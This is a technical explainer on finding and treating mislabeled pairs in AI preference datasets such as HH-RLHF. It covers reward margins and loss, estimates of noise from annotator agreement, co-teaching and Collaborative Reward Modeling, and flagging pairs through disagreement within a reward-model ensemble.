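# Filtering, reweighting and relabeling suspect pairs in preference datasets

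## What preference pairs are and how their labels go wrong

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between AI responses. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a recorded label showing which response someone judged better. This label may be wrong. Developers train chat assistants on such datasets because most requests have no single correct response. Most people can still say which of two holiday plans they would rather have, for example.

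Two projects from early 2022 set the pattern for collecting preference pairs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses give 36. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowd workers chatted with a model, picked one of two replies at every turn, and could mark how strongly they preferred it. Many cleaning methods are tested on the resulting dataset, Anthropic-HH or HH-RLHF. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

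Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that training usually gives a pair on which five annotators split 3 to 2 the same weight as one on which they voted 5 to 0.

### Margin and loss

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to give each response a score. Take the score of the response recorded as preferred and subtract the score of the other: the result is the reward margin, m. A negative m means that the model scores the rejected response higher. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, turns the margin into the probability that a person prefers the response on record:

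P = sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing −log P. With natural logarithms, the loss on one pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

| Margin m | P | Loss | 1 − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The last column is the absolute slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair affects the scores during training. A pair at −2 has about seven times the effect of a pair at 2. This is useful when the label is right and the model has something to learn, but it also gives a wrongly labeled pair more influence than the good ones.

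Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model itself on the pairs, and it keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Write A for the preferred response and B for the other, π for the probability that the model in training gives a response, and ref for the probability from the frozen copy. The DPO margin is then

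m = β · [log(π(A) / ref(A)) − log(π(B) / ref(B))]

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The margin is positive when training has raised the probability of A, relative to the reference, by a larger factor than that of B. It goes into the same loss as before.

The loss falls steadily as the margin rises, with no flat stretch and no turning point. So if one model supplies both numbers at one moment, sorting a dataset from highest loss to lowest and sorting it from lowest margin to highest give the same list. A method that drops high-loss pairs and a method that drops low-margin pairs can be the same method under two names. (Averages are an exception. Suppose two reward models give one pair margins of 0 and 0, and another pair 3 and −2.8. The second pair has the higher mean margin, 0.1 against 0, and also the higher mean loss, 1.45 against 0.69.)

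Methods differ in which model scores a pair, when it does so, and what they do with the pair afterward. Timing matters because at the first step of DPO, the model in training and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0, every loss is 0.69, and the scores can't rank the pairs. Late in training, the model may have memorized the wrong labels along with the right ones, in which case mislabeled pairs also get low losses. A held-out score, from a model that never trained on the pair, avoids this problem but requires training extra models.

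### What a low score can mean

A suspect pair is one that some such score marks as possibly mislabeled. Quite different things can be wrong with it.

The simplest error is a reversed label. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reread a subset of Anthropic-HH by hand and found an example in which a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked what else the assistant would recommend. The response labeled as preferred said that it was an expert on board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, a hike and cooking together.

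In a near tie, the responses are about equally good, and either label is defensible. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH and averaged their margins. In their example of a near tie, a user wants help with a running routine, and one response asks what kind of running interests the user while the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The mean margin is 0.0027, compared with −5.86 for their example of an incorrect label. Near ties are common. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who were allowed to call two responses equal did so for 30.9% of the pairs they ranked.

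Sometimes the prompt or both responses are bad, and the label hardly matters. Yeh and colleagues found prompts that asked the model to guess the user's eye color, and a conversation in which both responses gave the user advice on robbing a neighbor's house. The annotators had no way to mark both responses as bad, so they had to pick one.

Other pairs reflect real differences of taste. In one pair from the same dataset, a user asks what else to see in San Diego, and one response suggests Legoland and the zoo while the other suggests shopping and craft beer. The better answer depends on who is asking. Such pairs often don't have margins near zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that reward models separate the two responses about as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree, even when the training data include every annotator's vote. A pair can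 therefore have a large negative margin when the annotator simply had a different taste from the one the model favors.

Hard pairs, which are correctly labeled but difficult for the model, can also get low scores. Anthropic's researchers wrote one for an evaluation, with a question about how US presidential elections work. In one response the assistant admits that it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent account with the wrong number of electors. The honest response is better, but Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the fluent one.

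### What the agreement figures measure

Papers on noisy preferences often cite two numbers, 63% and 73%. Each measures something narrower than incorrect and ambiguous labels, though Wang and colleagues, for instance, offer both as evidence of such labels.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers 63% of the time, based on about 320 pairs. The researchers suspected that these pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. Anthropic had also chosen the workers for the quality of their writing, without checking whether they agreed with anyone else.

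The 73% comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, which produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%.

The agreement rate alone does not determine the noise rate, the share of pairs whose recorded label is wrong. Suppose two annotators each independently pick the better response with probability p. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement means p is about 0.84. Each annotator may err on 16% of pairs, which would make the noise rate 16%, not the 27% obtained by subtracting agreement from 100%. It is also possible that neither errs, since the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same 84-to-16 split for attentive people whenever the true margin is about 1.65.

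The 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers gives an even looser estimate of the noise rate. If the researchers never erred, the crowd workers were wrong on 37% of the pairs; if both groups erred equally often, each was wrong on about 25%. When two people make the same mistake, they still agree, so the true noise rate can be higher than the agreement rate suggests. Anthropic did not expect its workers to check facts, for example, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

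Disagreement between judges has been reported in the literature as label noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, state that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. One of their sources is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), for which they give a noise rate of 19 to 37% among crowd workers. That study reports that its human judges agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included, but it reports no noise rate. The 19 and 37% come from subtracting those agreement rates from 100%. The judges were mostly graduate students, whom the study treats as experts. The 37% also includes every case in which one judge chose a tie and another chose a winner.

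The experiment by Gao and colleagues is sounder than that statistic because they added the noise themselves. They treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted them at known rates, and trained smaller models on the results with DPO. At noise rates below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate against the model before preference training by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. So it matters a good deal whether a dataset has 16% wrong labels or 37%.

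Error probably accounts for a minor part of the disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes in two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples by hand and sorted the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the cases in one dataset and 24% in the other.

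Yeh and colleagues found plain mislabeling in only 2% of the low-agreement pairs they examined. When a label is obviously wrong, fresh readers agree with one another in rejecting it, so a sample of low-agreement pairs will contain few such mistakes. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence about the noise rate of the whole dataset.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from human error or faulty methods, from signal, which comes from people's own beliefs and experience. The distinction is hard to apply because people also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave scores of 87 and 54 on two occasions to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days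 and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. When the first preference was slight, the rate was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The study is small, but it suggests that many slight preferences are too unstable for a label to be right or wrong.

The share of pairs that a method flags is not a noise rate either, since it depends on the method. Wang and colleagues found negative mean margins for about a quarter of Anthropic-HH, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 39% of the examples in the same dataset with a different tool.

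### Remove, give less weight, relabel

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes cleaning as two steps, identifying the unreliable pairs and then treating them. Treating a pair means removing it, giving it less weight in training, or relabeling it. Relabeling usually means flipping the pair, which swaps the preferred and rejected responses.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, put all of these on a single scale. They give each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its recorded label as

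w · P + (1 − w) · (1 − P)

At w = 1 this is ordinary training. At w = ½ the expression equals ½ whatever the model's scores are, so the pair has no effect on training, which is equivalent to removing it. Values between ½ and 1 weaken the pair's effect, and w = 0 flips its label.

The right treatment depends on what is wrong with the pair. Flipping the label corrects the date-ideas pair, while removing the pair would discard useful data. Flipping the running-routine pair only replaces one arbitrary label with another. No label can fix the pair of burglary guides, so it should be removed. The San Diego pair is harder to handle, because using a model to remove or flip it would impose that model's preferences on the dataset.

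There is also a limit on how well any score can sort these cases. Luo and colleagues consider a pair whose true margin m is known exactly and whose label has a 50% chance of being flipped. Using that one label, even the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|m|)), which is 12% at a margin of 2 and 50% at a margin of 0. With a single vote per pair, then, no test can do more than barely better than chance at detecting a flipped label on a near tie.

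## Keeping the pairs with the smallest training loss

Small-loss selection means training only on the pairs that a model currently fits best. It adds little computation, because training already computes a loss for every pair and the only change is to skip the update for pairs with high losses. The method assumes that a wrong label usually produces a higher loss than a right one. This holds for random errors early in training, but it can fail badly in other cases.

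### Why loss carries information about errors

A network uses the same parameters for every example. If the response that answers the question is preferred in thousands of pairs, each of those pairs moves the parameters in a similar direction, and the model learns the pattern quickly. Other examples don't reinforce a random labeling error, so the model can fit it only by memorizing that one pair, which takes longer.

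Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) showed this with image classifiers in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. When they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They also trained a network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points. The network misclassified some images nearly every time, although nobody had altered their labels. So an example can also have a high early loss because it is hard.

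Loss provides similar information in preference data. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs, averaged the loss of each pair, and split the dataset into low-loss and high-loss halves. They then trained new reward models on each half and used them to train chat models. On helpfulness prompts, the chat model from the low-loss half won 40.7% of its comparisons and lost 21.6%. The model from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%, and the model from the high-loss half won 20.3% and lost 30.0%. In one of the high-loss pairs, a user asks what "antisocial" means. The response labeled as preferred is an apology for not understanding the question, while the rejected one gives a definition.

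Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) proved in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* that correctly labeled examples have lower losses than mislabeled ones under two conditions. The chance of an error may depend on the correct label but on nothing else about the example, and correct labels must outnumber each kind of wrong label.

For preference pairs, the simplest case is a dataset in which every pair has one right answer and a fixed share of labels is flipped at random. With 20% flipped, the best possible fit gives a recorded label a probability of 0.8 if it is correct and 0.2 if it is flipped. The losses are 0.22 and 1.61, which are easy to tell apart. With 40% flipped they are 0.51 and 0.92, and at 50% they are equal. The proof still works for a real model if its probabilities are never off by more than half the gap between the two ideal probabilities,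 which allows an error of 0.3 at 20% noise but only 0.1 at 40%.

### When low loss is misleading

Training loss stops being useful for identifying mislabeled pairs once the model memorizes them late in training, but this is less of a concern for reward models than for image classifiers. Han and colleagues trained image classifiers for 200 epochs in the experiments described below, while Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained their reward models for two.

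Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem for preference data. Suppose hurried annotators choose the longer response whenever both look plausible. The model learns to prefer longer responses, so the wrong labels get low losses, while pairs in which a careful annotator chose a short, correct response get high losses. Small-loss selection then discards the good labels and keeps the bad ones. Anthropic's crowd workers made this kind of error when they favored responses with broken web links. Pan and colleagues criticize loss-based filters for assuming that errors are equally likely everywhere, but acknowledge that their own method could also struggle with noise that resembles a systematic preference.

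The theory does not cover near ties. Their losses tend to stay near 0.69, so whether a filter keeps them depends mostly on the other pairs in the batch.

Most experiments on small-loss selection use labels that the researchers flipped at random. Random flips meet Gui and colleagues' first condition by construction, so these results show how well the method works in favorable circumstances.

### Co-teaching

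When a network selects its own training data, a wrong label it has already fitted has a low loss, so the network keeps it and fits it more closely. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) introduced the remedy that later work on preference data adopted. It trains two networks side by side from different random starting points. In each batch, each network selects its low-loss examples, and the other network trains on them.

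This helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) supports that assumption. It compared several networks and found that they learn in the same way but memorize in different ways. A random error that one network has memorized is therefore likely to have a high loss in the other. The finding also implies that both networks will learn an error that follows a pattern, so neither can filter it out for the other.

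Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the hardest test, they changed 45% of the labels in each class to one particular wrong class. Ordinary training reached 49.5% accuracy, a method in which a single network selects its own examples reached 58.1%, and co-teaching reached 72.6%. Exchanging examples between two networks made much less difference when half of all labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the other classes. The three scores were then 48.9%, 71.1% and 74.0%.

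### Collaborative Reward Modeling

Zhang, Jing and colleagues adapted co-teaching to preference pairs and also ordered the data from easy to hard. Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models as follows.

1. At the start of each epoch, one of the models scores every pair, and the program sorts the dataset from the highest reward margin to the lowest.
2. The program takes batches from the sorted dataset in order, so the easiest pairs come first.
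3. Both models compute a loss for every pair in the batch.
4. Each model's lowest-loss pairs form a list. The keep rate fixes the length of the list, for example 70% of the batch.
5. Each model trains on the other model's list.
6. After the last epoch, the researchers test both models on held-out data and keep the better one.

The same procedure works for DPO, with two language models in place of the reward models and the DPO margin for sorting.

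In an invented batch of ten pairs, four are flipped and the keep rate is 70%, so each model keeps the seven pairs on which its loss is lowest.

| Pair | Label | Loss, model 1 | Loss, model 2 | On model 1's list | On model 2's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.13 | 0.20 | yes | yes |
| 2 | correct | 0.20 | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| 3 | correct | 0.31 | 0.44 | yes | yes |
| 4 | correct | 0.37 | 0.26 | yes | yes |
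| 5 | correct | 0.55 | 1.04 | yes | yes |
| 6 | correct | 1.10 | 0.51 | no | yes |
| 7 | flipped | 1.78 | 1.46 | no | no |
| 8 | flipped | 1.39 | 1.70 | no | no |
| 9 | flipped | 0.47 | 1.24 | yes | no |
| 10 | flipped | 0.80 | 0.60 | yes | yes |

Model 1 trains on model 2's list, in which one pair in seven is flipped, and model 2 trains on model 1's list, in which two in seven are. Both lists have a smaller share of flipped pairs than the original data, which had four in ten.

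Model 1 has already fitted the wrong label of pair 9. If it filtered its own data, it would train on that pair again and drop pair 6, a correct pair that it currently gets wrong. With the exchange, model 1 trains on pair 6 and skips pair 9. However, model 2 now trains on pair 9, and because its loss there is high, the pair affects its scores nearly twice as strongly as it would have affected model 1's. The method relies on the other pairs to outweigh such mistakes. Pair 10 passes both filters, so both models train on it.

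Sorting and filtering partly work against each other, because a fixed keep rate per batch can achieve less as the ordering improves. If a dataset with 40% flipped labels were perfectly ordered, with every correct pair before every flipped one, a filter that keeps 70% of each batch would discard 30% of the correct pairs in the early batches and keep 70% of the flipped pairs in the late ones, no better than discarding pairs at random. Actual orderings are far from perfect, and the first is presumably close to arbitrary because it comes from a model that has not yet learned from any preference pair.

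### Results

In the main experiments, Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on HH-RLHF as published and on copies with 20% or 40% of the labels randomly flipped. The scores below are accuracies on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
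| One model filtering its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| One model, easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Two models, no ordering | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Full method, dropping 10% | 76.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| Full method, dropping 20% | 77.6 | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| Full method, dropping 30% | 75.3 | 77.2 | 74.4 |
| Full method, dropping 40% | 76.1 | 71.5 | 69.8 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the full method scored 74.4, a model filtering its own data scored 67.6, and ordinary training scored 64.4, which supports using a second model. A test with no added flips also supports it. Combining two independently trained reward models gave 68.8, while the two models from the full method scored 76.4 and 77.6 on their own. However, in a test with 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, the full method took 2.6 times as much computation and 2.2 times as long as training one model.

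The table also shows that much of the improvement comes from sorting the data from easy to hard, not from removing pairs. With 40% of pairs flipped, sorting without filtering scored 71.5, which accounts for 7 of the 10 points between ordinary training and the full method. Sorting alone also beat self-filtering at every noise level.

There are reasons to be careful with the ten-point gain. At 40% flips, accuracy rose by 13.7 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 3.8 on ordinary chat, but fell by 2.3 on safety and 9.2 on the harder chat questions. The plain average of the four categories rose by only 1.5 points, from 67.3 to 68.8. RewardBench scores can weight the categories differently, but no single weighting of these four results gives both 64.4 and 74.4. The appendix also seems to contain a copying error, since ordinary training has five identical scores on unflipped HH-RLHF and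 on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, with 40% flipped. On two other benchmarks, RMB and RM-Bench, the gains at 40% flips were between 1.3 and 4.0 points. The method probably helps, but it is unclear how much.

The researchers also measured flag precision, the share of flagged pairs whose label is wrong. They trained on data with 40% of the labels flipped, then flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Flag precision was 83% for Collaborative Reward Modeling, 78% for an ordinary reward model, and 40% for random choice. So an ordinary model's final losses identify flipped labels almost as well as Collaborative Reward Modeling does, even though the ordinary model trained on all of them.

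These precision figures do not apply to cleaner datasets. If only 10% of labels are wrong and a filter flags 40% of the pairs, its precision cannot exceed 25%, even with perfect scores.

Pan and colleagues tested the original co-teaching method as a baseline for reward modeling and found a small benefit. With 20% of labels flipped, it lowered the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.080 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.116 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.082 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their own method, which also considers the labels of similar examples, reached 0.063, 0.107 and 0.057. Their reward models were small networks on top of a frozen language model and learned from ratings of single responses, so the results are not directly comparable with those for preference pairs.

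In robotics, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) arranges three reward models in a ring, and each selects 60% of the pairs for the next. On a simulated hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, this raised the share of correct labels in the training data to about 80%. The robot succeeded more often than with self-filtering, though it also had a few expert demonstrations to learn from.

### When to start and how much to keep

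The filter needs to start after the losses begin to differ between correct and incorrect labels, but before the model memorizes the errors. Han and colleagues kept every example at first, then increased the share they dropped linearly over ten epochs until it matched the noise rate. Making this period five epochs longer or shorter made almost no difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Two epochs of reward model training are too few for such a schedule. Collaborative Reward Modeling filters from the first batch. Its early selections are probably close to random, which would waste some data but not favor any kind of pair. The natural equivalent of Han and colleagues' schedule would be to phase in filtering over the first few hundred batches. Gui and colleagues recommend averaging each example's loss over several epochs before selecting, because single losses fluctuate, but this requires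 a separate training run to compute the scores.

Researchers disagree on how much data to keep. Pan and colleagues found that the best share to keep is roughly the share of correct labels. Gui and colleagues advise keeping slightly less than that, and their default formula keeps 76% of the data when 20% of labels are wrong and 52% when 40% are wrong. Han and colleagues' MNIST results also favor keeping slightly less, but accuracy fell sharply when they dropped too much. With 45% of labels wrong, accuracy was 67% when they dropped half as many examples as there were wrong labels, 88% when they dropped as many, 98% when they dropped 1.25 times as many, and 69% when they dropped 1.5 times as many.

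Collaborative Reward Modeling did best with less filtering. With 40% of the pairs flipped, it scored 74.4 when it dropped 30% of each batch and 69.8 when it dropped 40%, even though HH-RLHF contains errors of its own and the true noise rate was probably above 40%. One likely reason is that preference pairs vary much more than handwritten digits. Digits are repetitive, so a network loses little when a filter discards some correct ones, but the preference pairs with the highest losses include correct pairs that the model still has to learn from.

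The exact best drop rate is uncertain, because the table gives one score per setting and no measure of how much scores vary between runs. With 20% of labels flipped, dropping 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs gave scores within about a point of each other. For preference data, it seems sensible to start with a drop rate somewhat below the estimated noise rate and to try one lower and one higher value.

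This method requires an estimate of the noise rate. Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest having human experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the dataset. Their own experiments did not need this step, because they knew how many labels they had flipped and used fixed drop rates of 20%, 20% and 30%.

For a dataset as large as HH-RLHF, with about 161,000 training pairs, 5% is more than the estimate needs. A sample of 400 pairs already determines a disagreement rate of 30% to within about 4.5 points, and the full 8,000 to within one point. Mistakes by the new annotators matter more. If the original label is wrong with probability e and the new one is independently wrong with probability r, the two disagree with probability

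d = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

and therefore

e = (d − r) / (1 − 2r)

If the new annotators disagree with 30% of the original labels and err on 10% of pairs, the noise rate is 25%. If they err on 15%, the noise rate is 21%. Letting them mark near ties and leaving those pairs out of the calculation also helps.

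## Flagging pairs by reward margin and by disagreement among reward models

Small-loss selection chooses which pairs to skip in each batch, and a pair skipped in one epoch can return in the next. An alternative is to score every pair once with several trained reward models and make a fixed list of suspect pairs before the final training. This takes more computation, but people can inspect the list, and averaging over several models reduces the effect of random variation in any single training run.

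### Ten reward models, two numbers per pair

Much later work on cleaning preference data builds on the procedure that Wang and colleagues used on HH-RLHF:

1. Train ten reward models on the same pairs, shuffling the pairs into a different order each time.
2. Compute the reward margin of every pair under each model.
3. Take the mean and the standard deviation, or spread, of the ten margins.

For M models with margins m₁ to m_M, the formulas are

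mean = (m₁ + … + m_M) / M

spread = √( [(m₁ − mean)² + … + (m_M − mean)²] / M )

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, even though all ten models had trained on those pairs with their recorded labels. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on OpenAI's summarization dataset, in which annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and found that about 15% of pairs had a negative mean.

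Ten reward models are enough to determine the sign of the mean margin for most pairs. The random error of a mean over ten models is roughly the spread divided by √10. In the mislabeled example from HH-RLHF, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the response labeled as preferred is "That's a tough one." The mean margin is −5.86 and the spread is 0.75, so the error is about 0.24, and another ten models would almost certainly give a negative mean again. For the running-routine pair, the mean is almost zero, the spread is 0.22 and the error is about 0.07, so another ten models could give either sign. Averaging does not remove errors that all ten models share.

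### Whether low margins indicate wrong labels

Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 label the 10% of HH-RLHF that they had held out for validation. They sorted these pairs by mean margin and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched 16% of the recorded labels in the lowest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 96% in the highest.

The 16% agreement applies only to the 500 pairs with the lowest means, about 3% of the roughly 17,000 pairs in the validation set, whereas something like a quarter of all pairs have a negative mean. Agreement rises from 16% in that bottom group to about 54% for pairs with means near zero. A filter that flags everything below zero will therefore include many pairs on which GPT-4 agrees with the annotator. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, although on the related task of comparing the outputs of trained models, it agreed with human annotators 91%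 of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

For the second test, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by mean margin, divided them into tenths, trained a reward model from scratch on each tenth, and measured each model's accuracy on the validation set.

| Training pairs, lowest margins first | Accuracy of a model trained on one tenth |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | below 50% |
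| 20–40% | about 50% |
| 40–100% | clearly above 50% |

Training on the highest tenth of pairs did not produce the best model. Training loss fell unusually fast while validation loss rose, which suggests that the model had learned some superficial pattern.

Training on purely random labels would give an accuracy of about 50%. A result below 50% means that the model learned a consistent preference from the lowest fifth, opposite to the preference in the rest of the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that these labels are incorrect. Many of them surely are, but the selection could produce the same result without any errors. If all annotators answered honestly and one in six preferred the less popular response, a model trained on only those minority votes would also do worse than chance on the validation set.

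Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths raised the accuracy of models trained on those pairs to about the level reached with ordinary data, so discarding the pairs would lose usable information. But a flipped label agrees, by construction, with the scores of the ten existing models. A new model trained on it partly copies those models, which can reinforce their biases.

Training on the whole dataset with only the lowest tenth flipped is closer to how a developer would use the method. Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, measuring accuracy against three sets of validation labels: the original ones, GPT-4's, and those on which the two agree. On all three, the ordinary model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps, just short of one pass through the data, and then declined, while the accuracy of the model trained with flipped labels stayed steady. On the original labels,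 however, the ordinary model reached the higher peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors shared by the training and validation labels, and note that the advantage disappears on the two sets cleaned with GPT-4. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on GPT-4's labels being more accurate than the annotators'.

They then trained chat models with these reward models and had GPT-4-turbo compare the outputs on 100 prompts per category. On harmful prompts, the model trained with flipped labels won 66 comparisons against ordinary training and lost 10. On requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20. On summaries of Reddit posts, it won 53 and lost 42, a difference that chance could easily produce. The benefit was clear only on harmful prompts, where Wang and colleagues suspect HH-RLHF has more labeling errors.

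### What the spread adds

The models disagreed most about pairs that they scored as very wrong or very right, not near ties. When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs into 20 groups by mean margin, the average spread formed a U, low and stable in the middle and rising toward both ends. The summarization data showed the same shape.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a singer's home address. The preferred response refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address. The label is clearly right, and the mean margin is 9.16. But the spread is 0.99, larger than for the "tough one" pair or the running-routine pair, so a filter that removed pairs with the largest spread would remove this one before the other two.

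Much of the U is probably an effect of scale. When margins are near 9, models' scores can differ by a whole point and still favor the same response. Wang and colleagues suggest that the U also arises because the models never fully fit the wrong labels and because the strongest pairs may contain simple patterns that some models rely on more than others. Dividing the mean by the spread removes most of the scale effect. The mean for the refusal pair is then 9.3 spreads above zero, the mean for the "tough one" pair is 7.8 spreads below zero, and the mean for the running-routine pair is almost zero.

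The reward models differ only in the order of their training data, so the spread between them measures how much that order matters. A small spread does not mean that people would agree about the pair. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model can give one response a much higher score than the other even when annotators are divided.

Four pairs with invented margins from five reward models show how the three rules can flag different pairs. The mean rule flags a pair if its mean margin is below 0, the spread rule if the spread of its margins is above 0.5, and the majority rule if at least three of the five models contradict the label.

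| Pair | Margins | Mean | Spread | Models against label | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear error | −2.1, −1.8, −2.4, −1.6, −2.1 | −2.00 | 0.28 | 5 | mean, majority |
| Near tie | −0.1, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 3 | majority |
| Split | 1.2, −0.8, 0.9, −0.9, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 2 | spread |
| One outlier | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, −2.4 | −0.20 | 1.10 | 1 | mean, spread |

Every rule except the spread cut flags the clear error, and the unanimous vote flags only that pair. The spread cut misses the error because the models agree that the label is wrong.

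The majority rule flags the near tie because a vote ignores the size of a margin, so −0.1 counts as much as −2.1. Letting a model abstain when its margin is close to zero would fix this. The mean, by contrast, is too sensitive to size. In the last pair, four of the five margins are positive, but the fifth is so negative that it pulls the mean below zero, while the median would stay positive.

Only the spread identifies the split pair, and its margins don't show whether the label is right, so flipping the label or removing the pair would be a guess. A new human label would be more useful, and *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites several projects that use disagreement among reward models to choose which comparisons to send to annotators.

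### Where to set the cut

A cut at zero flags every pair whose label the models contradict on average. A percentage cut flags a fixed share of the dataset with the lowest margins, however high those margins are. Yeh and Li use a percentage cut in their version of the method, with eight reward models and shares of 10, 20, 30 or 40%. On HH-RLHF, where about a quarter of the mean margins were negative, a 40% cut would include many pairs whose labels the models support. On the summarization data, even a 20% cut would include such pairs. The margin at the cut is therefore worth checking before removing anything, and a percentage cut that extends above zero is a bad basis for flipping labels because it would reverse some that the models support.

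A filter can also ignore the sign of the margin. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a single reward model and rank pairs by the absolute value of the margin. Taken literally, their formula treats a margin of −3 the same as a margin of 3. Dropping low values would remove near ties but keep the pairs whose labels the model contradicts most strongly.

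Two of their results suggest that they actually used signed margins. When they trained on the low end of the ranking, the accuracy of the reward models dropped below 50%. And when GPT-4 relabeled 512 pairs, it agreed with fewer than half of the recorded labels in the lowest fifth, compared with 83% in the highest. Near ties should give about 50% in both tests. (The GPT-4 result is weak evidence by itself, because a fifth of the sample is only about 100 pairs.)

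The method helped, whichever version they ran. Keeping the 60% of pairs with the highest values raised a Llama 2 chat model's win rate against the test set's preferred responses from 80% to 90%. They tried several shares and this one gave the best result, so the typical gain is smaller. Anyone reusing the method should check the sign in the code.

### A committee from outside

The scoring models don't have to be trained on the dataset they score. Yeh and colleagues describe using a committee of existing reward models to check human labels. Yeh and Li built such a committee from six public models with high scores on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

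Public reward models score on different scales, so a margin of 2 from one model may indicate less confidence than a margin of 0.5 from another. In a plain average, the model with the widest scale would dominate. Voting solves this problem, which is less severe among ten models that share an architecture and a training set.

Reward models trained on the target dataset learn its conventions. If the annotators were instructed to prefer short answers, the models learn that preference and flag pairs that depart from it. They also learn the annotators' habitual mistakes, so they don't flag those. A committee of reward models trained on other data could flag these mistakes if its training labels were better. But it would also flag pairs where annotators correctly preferred the short answer, because its training data didn't reflect that instruction. The choice between the two therefore depends on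 whether the dataset's conventions should be kept or corrected.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked open DPO datasets with an independent reward model and found that it contradicted a "non-negligible portion" of labels in most task categories. As with any filter, the share of labels flagged is not the share that are wrong. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that a majority of their committee had voted against. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and many of the pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data.

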